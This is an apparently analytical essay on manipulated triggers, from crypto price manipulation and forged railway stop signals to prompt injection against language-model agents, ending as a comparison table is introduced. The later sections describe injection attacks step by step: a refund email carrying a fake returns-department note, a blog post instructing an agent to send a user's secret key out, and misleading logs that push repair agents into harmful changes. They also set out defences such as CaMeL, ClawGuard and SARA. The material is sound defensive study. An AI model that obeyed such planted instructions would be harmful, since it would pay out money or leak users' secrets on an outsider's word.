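In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took more than $100 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that lent automatically against customers' positions, by moving the price of its token, MNGO. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how he did it. Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite positions in a contract that followed MNGO's price, so that one would gain if the price rose and the other if it fell. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, which raised the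 price, and borrowed against the first position. When he sold the MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the second position, leaving almost nothing on Mango Markets.

Using a price averaged over time would have forced him to keep buying for longer, and a cap on loans backed by MNGO positions would have limited the loss whatever the price did. Comparing prices across the three platforms would not have exposed him, because he was buying on all of them. Looking only for suspicious rises would have missed the part of the scheme that profited from the fall.

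Eisenberg publicly called what he had done a legal and profitable trading strategy. In 2024 a jury in New York convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). Regulators had also brought actions against him, as Akin Gump's *A Fractured Framework* (2023) describes.

In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions. He found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. WilmerHale notes that prosecutors in another district could bring those charges. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had told the platform anything false. The platform had no rule against manipulation and no formal requirement to repay, and it had itself measured the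 collateral's market value.

Prosecutors have appealed Avraham Eisenberg's acquittal in the Mango Markets case. In their brief of 22 December 2025, they argue that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that the platform's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and maintain enough collateral, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They also compare the lending program to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could change or pause it. The appeal appears to be undecided. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), dated 26 November, still treats the acquittal as standing.

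Another judge in the same court has since relied on it. On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who were accused of taking $25 million from the owners of automated trading programs. The programs looked for other people's pending purchases and tried to profit by trading around them. The brothers placed pending transactions as bait, then used a software flaw to substitute different ones after the programs had committed their money. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that the programs' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow. Clarke ruled that the owners' expectations did not turn the bait into a promise, so the prosecution had not proved a false statement.

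Both cases concerned wire fraud on systems without binding terms of use, and an appeal court may yet reject the reasoning in the first, but designers of pathways should not assume that the law will treat a manipulated trigger as fraud. Steptoe suggests that clearer rules or binding terms might have made a difference in the brothers' case. A lending platform could require borrowers to accept terms that prohibit manipulating collateral prices and oblige them to repay. These terms would barely slow the system. They won't stop an anonymous borrower from taking the money, but they may help the platform recover it.

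### Claims that meet every formal condition

A false invoice is easier to recognise as fraud because it contains an untrue statement. But a careful impostor will make every field match the system's records, so the payment may go out long before anyone discovers the fraud. The table gives three examples, with rough delays for an ordinary business.

| Claim | What the system can confirm | What may still be false | Further check and delay | How the check can fail |
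|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The supplier is on the approved list and the amount matches an order | The bank account belongs to an impostor | Staff phone the supplier about any new account: hours or a day | The impostor has already changed the phone number on file |
| Refund request | The order exists and the amount matches | The parcel arrived undamaged | The retailer waits for the item to come back: about a week | The customer sends back something else and nobody opens the box |
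| Payment mandate, such as a direct debit instruction | The account exists and the name matches | The account holder never agreed | The bank asks the holder to approve the mandate: minutes or days | The holder approves by reflex, or a thief has the holder's phone |

Authentication can stop a stranger from requesting a refund in a customer's name, but it can't stop a real customer from lying about the parcel. Only the account holder can confirm that a direct debit mandate is genuine, so checking the organisation that collects the payment is not enough. Bacs vets these organisations, but an honest one can still receive a form on which someone has entered another person's account details.

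The hypothetical retailer could ask for a photograph of the damage. This takes the customer a minute and might discourage casual cheating, but the customer may edit the photograph or send one of a different item. A written description and a photograph from the same customer therefore count as one source, like two news outlets repeating the same post. The delivery company's records are more independent, and the system can check them immediately. They can show that a parcel arrived, which helps with claims of non-delivery, but they usually can't show whether the contents were broken.

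If the retailer waited for the item to come back, it could inspect the item before paying the refund. But at 500 refunds a day, a one-week wait would keep 3,500 customers waiting for a total of $140,000 at any time. Somebody would also have to pay the return postage on goods that may be worthless. The retailer might shorten the wait by paying as soon as the delivery company scans the return label, but a customer could then trigger a refund by sending back a box of old newspapers.

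With invoices, the false claim may arrive well before the payment it affects. An impostor writes to say that a supplier has changed banks, and an employee updates the record. Weeks later the real supplier sends a correct invoice for delivered goods, and the system pays the impostor. Every check on the invoice succeeds because the false information is in the supplier record. The change of bank details therefore needs its own row in the inventory and its own confirmation. Staff should phone a number the company held before the request arrived, because the impostor will answer any reply to the email.

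## Emergency stops, automatic blocks and retaliation set off on purpose

People who manipulate prices or send false invoices want the money that the action releases. An outsider who sets off a protective action, such as an emergency brake or a network block, may want only the action itself, because stopping a train or locking an account already does harm. Protective actions are also unusually easy to set off, because designers build them to work within seconds and on weak evidence. Waiting for proof could lead to deaths or lost data. In Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*, Yaniv Mallet of the railway security company Cylus says that the designers of many older rail systems saw no danger in a stopped train. They did not plan for someone deliberately stopping trains on a large scale.

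A designer who demands stronger evidence will miss more real emergencies, and one who accepts weaker evidence will cause more false stops. Suppose p is the probability that an alarm is genuine, M is the cost of ignoring a genuine alarm, and F is the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

If a missed emergency does 99 times as much harm as a false stop, the system should act on any alarm with more than a 1% chance of being genuine. A well-designed system could therefore be wrong nearly every time it stops. But an outsider then needs only very weak evidence to trigger a stop, and each false alarm makes the next alarm less likely to be genuine.

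### The Polish railway stops of August 2023

In August 1980 a freight train near Otłoczyn, in Poland, set off without permission towards an oncoming passenger train. The dispatchers knew what was about to happen but had no way to stop either train, and 67 people died. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in a Polish railway magazine, traces the country's radio-stop system to this crash. A railway worker who sees danger sends a sequence of tones by radio, and every train on that channel within a range of up to several kilometres brakes automatically.

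The receiver on the train does not check who sent the tones. Notes from Poland (2023), citing the security website Niebezpiecznik, reported that the signal has no encryption or authentication and that instructions for producing it are public. According to Cylus, the specification was online so that different companies' equipment would work together.

Late on Friday 25 August 2023, someone repeatedly broadcast the signal around Szczecin, in the north-west, mixed with the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. About 20 passenger and freight trains stopped, and service resumed within hours. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PLK), which runs the national rail network, said that more than 20 connections were delayed and that passengers were not in danger.

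Other stops followed. On Sunday police in Białystok, on the other side of the country, arrested two men, one of them a police officer, over three signals sent that morning in the surrounding region. Prosecutors did not charge them with the stops at Szczecin. Radio Kraków reported that 25 more trains had stopped in four other regions by 1 p.m. on Tuesday.

Officials disagreed about who was responsible. One government security official had no doubt that Russia was behind the stops. Stanisław Żaryn, a spokesman for the security services, thought Russia had an interest in destabilising Poland but had no information tying Russia to the stops. Niebezpiecznik called the incidents pranks. The signal is so easy to send that the method reveals almost nothing about who sent it.

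The rail regulator had already counted between 482 and 709 unauthorised signals each year from 2018 to 2022. Thieves sent some of them to stop freight trains and steal fuel or gravel. In 2021, investigators could not identify the sender in 460 of the 706 recorded uses of the system.

#### Was it reasonable to keep such a weak signal?

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that radio-stop had prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and the middle of 2017. PLK recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals in the same period, or about 32 for every accident prevented. By the formula above, trains should obey the signal if an accident costs more than 32 false stops. (This leaves out false alarms by railway staff, which would raise the figure.)

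Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PLK, said that false stops delayed passenger trains by between less than a minute and somewhat more than ten. He told Radio Kraków that the dispatcher and driver talk as soon as a signal arrives, and the train moves on within minutes if there is no emergency. Most collisions would do far more harm than 32 such delays. If a stricter check had blocked 90% of the unauthorised signals but also made 5% of the genuine ones fail, it would have avoided about 1,690 false stops over those five and a half years and allowed about three more accidents, which looks like a bad trade.

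The calculation depends on false stops doing little harm, but an outsider who chooses the time and place can make them more harmful. Merchel maintained that they never affect safety. But after a man was arrested in Wrocław in April 2025, Poland's internal security agency, ABW (2025), accused him of stopping trains on the city's bridges for more than a year and of risking a large-scale disaster. Several agencies took several months to catch him, so the prospect of arrest is a weak deterrent.

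#### What Poland has changed since

In November 2023 the government ordered PLK to deal with the problem and report on it every month, according to the infrastructure ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). PLK bought 500 radio sets that can use a modified stop signal, which outsiders would find harder to imitate. In February 2025 it was still installing them and had not begun studying what the new signal should be, according to a second letter from the ministry (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Trains also need suitable receivers. Merchel estimated that replacing the equipment would cost about 200 million złoty and said the train companies would pay most of it.

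The longer-term answer is GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways. PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe (PLK) announced in *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową* (2026) that GSM-R would cover about 1,500 km of line from early 2026 and greatly reduce the risk of unauthorised stops. None of the lines listed runs to Szczecin. A separate upgrade of train control between Poznań and Szczecin should finish by 2029 at the latest, according to CUPT's *Huge support from the European Funds for improvement of railway safety* (2026). The full GSM-R project covers about 14,000 km, and PLK had just finished tests on one main line in October 2026, as nettg.pl's *PLK zakończyły testy łączności GSM-R na CMK* reports. The ministry has said the old system can be removed completely only once GSM-R is running, and in January 2025 it could not give a date. Until then, an unauthenticated signal will probably still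 stop trains on much of the network.

Piotr Combik, of an association of Polish security managers, told Industrial Cyber that losing the GSM-R connection also triggers emergency braking. One control centre serves many more trains than a single radio-stop signal can reach, so the effect could be much wider. A failure in Germany gives an idea of the scale. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reported that trains stopped throughout the country on the evening of 23 June 2026. The stoppage lasted about two and a half hours, and German media blamed a faulty software update, according to Geekweek's *Paraliż kolejowy w Niemczech. Wstrzymano pociągi w całym kraju*. Most trains continued to the next station first, so the halt was orderly, and nobody has suggested an attack. But if losing the connection is enough to trigger braking, an outsider could cause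 it by jamming the radio, and authenticating messages would not prevent this.

### The brake link on American freight trains

American freight trains often carry a radio device on the last wagon. The driver can use it to apply the brakes from the rear as well as the front, which helps on a long train because air brakes take time to act along its length. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that outsiders could send brake commands to this device. The agency's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) lists two possible results, a sudden stop and brake failure.

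The link protects each message only with a checksum, a short code calculated from the message's contents. A checksum reveals accidental transmission errors, but it can't show who sent a message, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the correct checksum.

An attacker would have to be within radio range, and by September 2025 nobody had reported an attack to CISA. The lack of reports is somewhat reassuring because the industry had known of the weakness for 20 years, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. An attack could still have gone unreported, because a crew might blame an unexplained stop on faulty equipment. The possible harm is also greater than in Poland, where Combik says the radio signal can only apply the brakes.

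Authentication should in principle be easier for the American link, because it joins the two ends of one train and the rear device needs to trust only one sender. The Polish signal has to work for any railway worker who sees danger, whichever company's trains are nearby. In practice, though, several manufacturers make the American devices, which all have to work together. The Association of American Railroads is pursuing new equipment and protocols. CISA's interim advice includes using firewalls and keeping control systems off the internet, but neither would stop a forged radio message.

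### Security systems turned on their owners

Designers of automatic network defences must also choose between acting quickly and waiting for proof. Attackers can forge source addresses to make a tool such as Fail2ban block an innocent party, and the harm is greater when that party is a business partner. If forged traffic led a retailer's firewall to block the company that processes its card payments, customers could not pay by card.

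Forging an alarm can be simple because many detection systems look for known patterns. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008) describes tools that read the published patterns of a free detection program and generate matching traffic. The traffic itself does no damage, but the alerts can overwhelm staff and hide a real attack. If each alert also triggers a block, the forger can choose who gets blocked.

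The program's developers responded by ignoring traffic outside a properly opened connection, which requires the same two-way exchange that makes Fail2ban harder to fool. As Tedesco and Aickelin point out, this can't cover every case. Some real attacks consist of a single message, and some kinds of traffic never open a connection, so a system that ignores both will miss real attacks.

They propose limiting the rate of alerts instead. Each kind of alert gets an allowance that refills at a steady pace, and the system only counts any alerts beyond it. When they replayed a recorded flood, a limit of two alerts a second, with bursts of up to 20, cut the total from 300,741 to 696. A crude limit might discard an important alert, so they set separate limits for the different steps of known attacks, which requires knowing those steps well. A similar allowance could restrict how many addresses a firewall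 blocks in an hour, although a real attack from thousands of computers would soon use it up.

#### Account lockouts

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, to stop thieves from guessing. Anyone who knows a username can therefore lock its owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Usernames are rarely secret, because they are often email addresses. Someone bidding in an online auction could lock out a rival this way just before the sale closes.

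A stronger password does not help, because the attacker wants the login to fail. The site could count failures separately for each device and keep accepting devices the owner has used before, so the owner could still log in on a familiar laptop while the site blocked the attacker. But an owner with a new phone could still be locked out, and a thief who spreads password guesses over many devices would get more attempts.

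#### Harmless files that antivirus software deletes

Antivirus programs have traditionally recognised malicious files by signatures, short patterns of data found in known malware. A harmless file that contains the same pattern can set off the same response. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017), Christian Wressnegger and colleagues worked out signatures from four commercial products and used them to make the software attack its owner's data.

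An outsider only needs a way to get some text into the file, not permission to edit it. For instance, a mail program may store many messages in one file, and anyone can add to that file by sending a message. If the scanner finds a signature in the new message and deletes the whole file, the owner loses the other messages too. The researchers demonstrated this with stored email, and also showed how an attacker could make the scanner delete a log that recorded password guessing.

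These results are old, and modern products use evidence besides signatures. Many also quarantine suspicious files, and the owner can restore them. Quarantine limits the damage from a forged signature but doesn't prevent it, since a program may stop working while its file is missing.

#### Automated defenders that choose their own response

Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, argues that experts who write response rules by hand work slowly and make mistakes. He instead treats the choice of response as a mathematical game between attacker and defender, and tests the resulting strategies on a working copy of a computer network. The objective can include both stopping attacks quickly and keeping services running, so a needless block counts against the defender. Such a strategy depends on how accurately it models the attacker, and someone who wants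 to provoke a block behaves differently from someone who wants to get in.

Outsiders can also provoke a response by misleading a language model. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2025), Dario Pasquini and colleagues tested AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They sent requests that caused errors, knowing that the system would record part of each request in its logs. The recorded text gave a plausible but false explanation of the fault, and the agents made harmful changes while trying to repair it. These agents handled general IT operations and were not dedicated security systems. Still, the experiment makes Dykstra's constructed example, in which a defensive agent blocks a legitimate service, look more realistic.

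### Automatic retaliation and catalytic war

A false block mainly hurts the organisation that imposes it and the people it cuts off, but a counterattack can hit someone uninvolved. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* about an agency programme called MonsterMind. By his account, it would automatically detect and block foreign cyberattacks, and could also strike back without human involvement.

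Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent countries. Someone in China might make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. Checking for forged addresses would not solve this. If the attacker has taken over the hospital's computer, the traffic really does come from there, even though the hospital didn't send it. Public knowledge of the programme rests largely on Snowden's account, but his objection applies to any system that retaliates against the apparent source.

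The formula from the start of the section requires much stronger evidence for retaliation than for stopping a train. A false stop delays trains by minutes and a missed emergency may kill people, so weak evidence is enough to stop. A mistaken counterattack could damage a hospital or start a conflict, while a country that waits can usually still block the incoming traffic and retaliate later. If a mistaken counterattack would do 99 times as much harm as waiting, the system should be more than 99% sure who is responsible before it retaliates, and network traffic alone will rarely justify that confidence.

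A third party might also want the two sides to fight. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers provoked by a third, and Herman Kahn discussed the idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The usual objections were that a small country could hardly imitate a superpower's attack and that leaders would investigate before responding. Cyberattacks weaken the first objection because they are cheaper to carry out and easier to disguise, and automatic retaliation removes the second because it happens before leaders can investigate.

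Suppose countries A and B both have systems that retaliate immediately. An outsider attacks A through computers in B, and A's system strikes those computers. B's system detects the strike and retaliates against A. Only the first trigger was misleading. Each later attack really does come from the other country, so better detection would not end the exchange. This is the chain of rules described earlier, except that neither country can inspect the other's rules beforehand.

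### Remedies and their weaknesses

**Authenticating the signal** is the most direct defence against forged radio commands. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code for each message, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong code. The message must also include the time or a running number, so that an outsider can't record a genuine alarm and replay it. But someone with a stolen radio, or an employee with a grudge, can still send a valid signal. During the changeover, while some radios still send the old signal, trains must either obey it and remain open to forgery or ignore it and risk missing a real emergency. A fault in the keys could also make a receiver reject a genuine alarm, so a railway may reasonably hesitate to adopt authentication.

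An organisation can also keep **a list of addresses that its systems must never block**. The retailer's list would include its payment company and its delivery company. This protects the most important connections even when the detection system is wrong, but it also gives an attacker who breaks into one of those companies a route that the firewall will not close. The list needs upkeep, as Hardy found with lists of sensitive files, because partners change their addresses and somebody else may later receive an old one. The system should still raise an alert about a listed address, so that a person can decide what to do.

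**Graded responses** start with a mild action. A website might slow down repeated login attempts, then ask for a second proof of identity, and lock the account only if the attempts continue. Outsiders then have to work harder to cause serious harm, and staff have longer to notice. But real attackers also get more time, and they may learn to stay just below the next step. Mild steps are not enough in some emergencies. A slight reduction in speed, for example, would not have saved the trains at Otłoczyn. In such emergencies it is better to stop at once and make restarting quick, as Polish dispatchers do when they call the driver.

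**Automatic expiry** limits how long a mistake lasts. The sample Fail2ban configuration bans an address for two weeks, so an outsider who forges one burst of failed logins from a partner's address can cut that partner off for the whole period. If bans lasted ten minutes, the outsider would have to do this 2,016 times to block the partner for as long, and somebody would probably notice. But a patient attacker can wait for a short ban to end, so many systems lengthen the ban after each offence. This also lets an outsider who keeps forging the same address block it for longer each time. Expiry can't undo a response that has deleted a file or damaged another country's computers, which is one reason to restrict security systems to reversible responses.

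## When a language model decides: instructions hidden in what it reads

A trigger such as "five failed logins within a day" depends on a few fixed fields, and an outsider can influence it only through what those fields record. If a language model reads messages and decides whether to act, its decision is the trigger, and any text it reads can affect that decision. The inventory then has to list all of this text as trigger inputs, along with everyone who can write or change it. For a refund system, the text might include the customer's email, its attachments, earlier correspondence and the seller's product description.

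Prompt injection plants instructions in the text a language model reads. The injection is direct if the outsider types the instructions into the model's input box, and indirect if the model reads them in a document, web page or email. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a request for an interview in a CV, and the recruiter's model follows it.

### One refund claim, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical retailer replaces its menu of complaint types with a language model that reads customers' emails. The managers instruct the model to approve a claim only if the customer reports damage or non-delivery. A customer has bought a $40 lamp that works, but dislikes the colour.

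1. The customer emails to complain about the colour, and adds a sentence worded like a note from the returns department, stating that the order already qualifies for a refund.
2. The retailer's program joins the managers' instructions, the order record and the email into one long text, called a prompt, and passes it to the model.
3. The model should treat the added sentence as part of the customer's email. Instead it treats the sentence as guidance from the retailer and answers "approve".
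4. The program confirms that the order exists, that the amount matches it and that the amount is no more than $200.
5. The program pays the customer $40.

The customer could have got the same $40 by falsely claiming that the lamp was broken, so the injection gained them very little. They could have used the added sentence to gain more if the model had also been able to choose the amount, change the account that receives the money or look up other customers' orders.

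The text can also come from someone who has made no claim. If the model reads product descriptions, a seller could affect the claims of everyone who bought a product by adding a sentence to its description.

### Why the flaw may never go away completely

In December 2025 David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in websites that use databases. These sites inserted whatever a visitor typed into their database commands, so a visitor could type something that the database ran as part of the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

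Language models have no such separation. The managers' instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as untrusted, or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI has also acknowledged this possibility, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw*.

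He advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can achieve. In the worst case, the outsider can do whatever the model's tools allow, so the main protection should be ordinary code that restricts the model's actions. He is wary of filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the request. He also recommends logging failed actions, since attackers usually need several tries and early failures may reveal the attack. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

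He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's email, the retailer's model could then submit a claim, as the customer could, but not approve one. This is safe, but it defeats the purpose of having the model decide, so a retailer that wants automatic approval has to accept some risk of injection.

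*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the software security organisation OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to language models. Few incidents are known so far. Attackers may still have easier methods, but some victims may also not have noticed an attack. The lamp refund, for example, would look like any other approved claim in the retailer's log.

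### How far training and filters have reduced the risk

Much of the public evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes co-wrote a paper on one such competition (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026).

On 1 December 2026 the company launched a public tracker of model safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Models that anyone can download and run did much worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives attackers' success rates of 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi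 K3.1 Pro. An organisation that switches to a cheaper model could therefore make a pathway far easier to exploit without changing any of its rules.

Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself. It also does private evaluations for AI companies, so it is not fully independent of the industry. But Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection even though Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which is some evidence against favouritism.

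Developers' own reports show rapid improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker.

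Filters and other safeguards around the model also help. In a test of Claude Opus 4.8 as a programming agent, they cut the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat.

The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would meet, up to about 2.3% of scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence, but real attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

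The number of attacks a model is trained on is a poor guide to its safety. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH universities. One tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and the other found 4,282. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on both copies in 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers suspect that the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks.

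They then built a system that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained models on the results. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against these models. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

### Why a low rate still matters when attempts are cheap

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

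1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 1% each, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time. At 0.2% each, the figure is still 18%.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The table compares the formula with measured results for three Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

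| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower partly because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. If half of all scenarios were immune and attempts in the other half succeeded 9.4% of the time, the average success rate would be 4.7%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable ones, or about 50% of the total. A designer therefore can't tell from a published average how vulnerable a particular system is.

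At the retailer, a customer whose claim fails can reword the email and send it again. If each try takes a minute and works 1% of the time, the customer has an even chance of success within 69 tries, or a little over an hour. At 0.2%, the same chance would take nearly six hours, but a program could send the emails much faster. Once a wording works, the customer can reuse it on other orders or share it, and it may then succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

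The retailer could send a claim to a person after the model has rejected it twice. If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, this reduces the chance of a successful injection on any one order to about 2%. Each review costs $6, and the reviews would also help honest customers whose claims the model misunderstood.

### Taking authority away from the text

Even if attempts are limited, the payment still depends on how the model reads an email. In several recent designs, the model can propose an action, but a separate program decides whether to allow it, based on something the outsider can't alter, such as an approval record or the user's original request.

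*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple defence on agents that help run computer networks. These agents read tickets, alerts and chat messages, any of which might falsely state that a manager has approved a change. The defence is a program that ignores such statements and checks the organisation's change-management records for an approval that covers the specific device, change and time.

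The researchers ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small models. With no defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the 240 runs. Warnings in the prompt and similar measures reduced this to 18–26%, and a second model acting as judge reduced it to 10%. Banning the most dangerous tool reduced it to 5% but also blocked every legitimate change. The program that checked the records allowed no unsafe actions and let every approved change through. However, each test covered only one decision, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the records. Such a check would not have stopped the Drift thieves, because they tricked signers into giving valid approvals.

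Records can also be wrong by accident. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) describes a program that wrongly approves a transaction because a record shows a low risk score from a credit check. The label is out of date. The score came from a sanctions check, which has a stricter limit, and the current score is slightly higher. No outsider's text influenced the decision.

Many tasks have no approval record to check. An employee who asks an agent to find a report and send it to a colleague has approved only that task, so the program has to work out what the request permits.

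#### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL is a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. David C counts it among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The second extracts values, such as a date or a file name, from the untrusted material, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the organisation's policies before each action.

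Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The first model writes a plan to search for the report and send the result to Alice. If the report contains a request to send a copy to someone else, the second model may read that request but can't add a step to the plan.

A plan written in advance can't cover everything. If the employee asks the agent to do whatever a project's checklist requires, nobody can know the steps until the agent reads the checklist. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) consider CaMeL unsuitable for open-ended agents that choose their actions as they go.

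#### ClawGuard: checking rules at every action

ClawGuard lets the agent choose its steps but checks each one against rules. Before the agent uses any tool, the model reads the user's request and proposes which commands, files and internet addresses the agent needs for the task and which it should avoid. The user can edit these rules before they take effect. The organisation can also set permanent rules that no task can override, such as a ban on reading stored passwords.

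The checking program then treats each proposed action as follows:

- If any part of the action matches a prohibition, the program blocks it.
- If every part matches the permitted lists, the action runs.
- In all other cases, the program asks the user, and blocks the action if no answer comes in time.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise some blog posts. One post contains an instruction to send the user's secret login key to an outside address. The agent tries to send it, but the program blocks the attempt, both because the task doesn't permit that type of command and because a permanent rule protects the key.

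The researchers tested five recent models on six sets of attacks and refused every request for approval. Without ClawGuard, the models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks that hid instructions in web pages and documents. With ClawGuard, they resisted all of these attacks in 13 of 15 combinations of model and test, and more than 99% in the other two.

Attacks hidden in the agent's own tools were harder to stop. An agent may load skill files, which explain how to do a type of task, and descriptions of tools that other companies provide. These files normally contain instructions, so a malicious instruction doesn't stand out. In the three sets of these attacks, the undefended models resisted 57%, 62% and 76% on average. With ClawGuard, they resisted 87%, 90% and 94%.

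Without an attack, agents using ClawGuard completed 87.4% as many tasks as they did without it when the researchers refused all requests for approval, and 95.1% as many when they allowed up to three per task. Most of the loss came from web tasks, which involve many sites. The protection therefore depends partly on users answering these requests carefully, but Claude Code users approve nearly all of theirs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, found that outside content can lead coding agents to request broader permissions than the task needs.

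#### SARA: recording which actions the text suggested

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) separates what prompted an action from what authorises it. An agent often needs outside text to finish a job. In the quarterly report example, it has to search to learn the file's name. Using that name fills in a detail of the task the employee approved, but following a request in the file to send a copy elsewhere would extend the task. The paper's system, SARA, is designed to let the agent use such details and to block any extension of the task.

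It works in five steps.

1. **Recording the user's authority.** Before the agent starts, SARA turns the request into a list of permitted effects, such as sending this report to Alice.
2. **Examining outside text separately.** A language model reads each result that a tool returns, without seeing the user's request, and decides whether the text would prompt a specific action by itself. It doesn't judge whether the text is malicious. An email address in a signature is ordinary information. The same address in a request to forward the report goes on record as a suggested recipient.
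3. **Switching on full review.** Once any text has suggested an action, SARA reviews every later action that would change something outside the agent.
4. **Requiring three kinds of support.** The action must fit the user's request, follow from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded, and have an acceptable source for each detail, such as the recipient or amount. If any of these is missing, SARA refuses the action and tells the agent why, so that it can try another way.
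5. **Remembering where a detail came from.** A suggested recipient doesn't become acceptable because the same address turns up again in a later search. Only the user's request can authorise it.

Without the fifth step, an attacker's address might appear first in an instruction and then in the results of a harmless search, and the program might accept it because it came from a legitimate step. When the researchers removed this rule, attack success rose from 0.06% to 0.65% on one benchmark and from 0.17% to 0.75% on the other. Removing the ability to refuse an action over a single detail raised the rates more, to 2.49% and 2.73%. An attacker can often keep the action the same and change only the recipient.

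SARA roughly doubles the text the models process. It also relies on a language model to notice suggested actions. If that model misses the first one, full review never switches on and the agent's next action runs as usual.

#### How the designs compare

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also tested CaMeL, ClawGuard and other defences under the same conditions, on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 92 ordinary tasks and 3,528 attacks on work such as banking and travel booking. AgentDyn has 141 tasks and 5,202 attacks, and its tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. The table gives the results for agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

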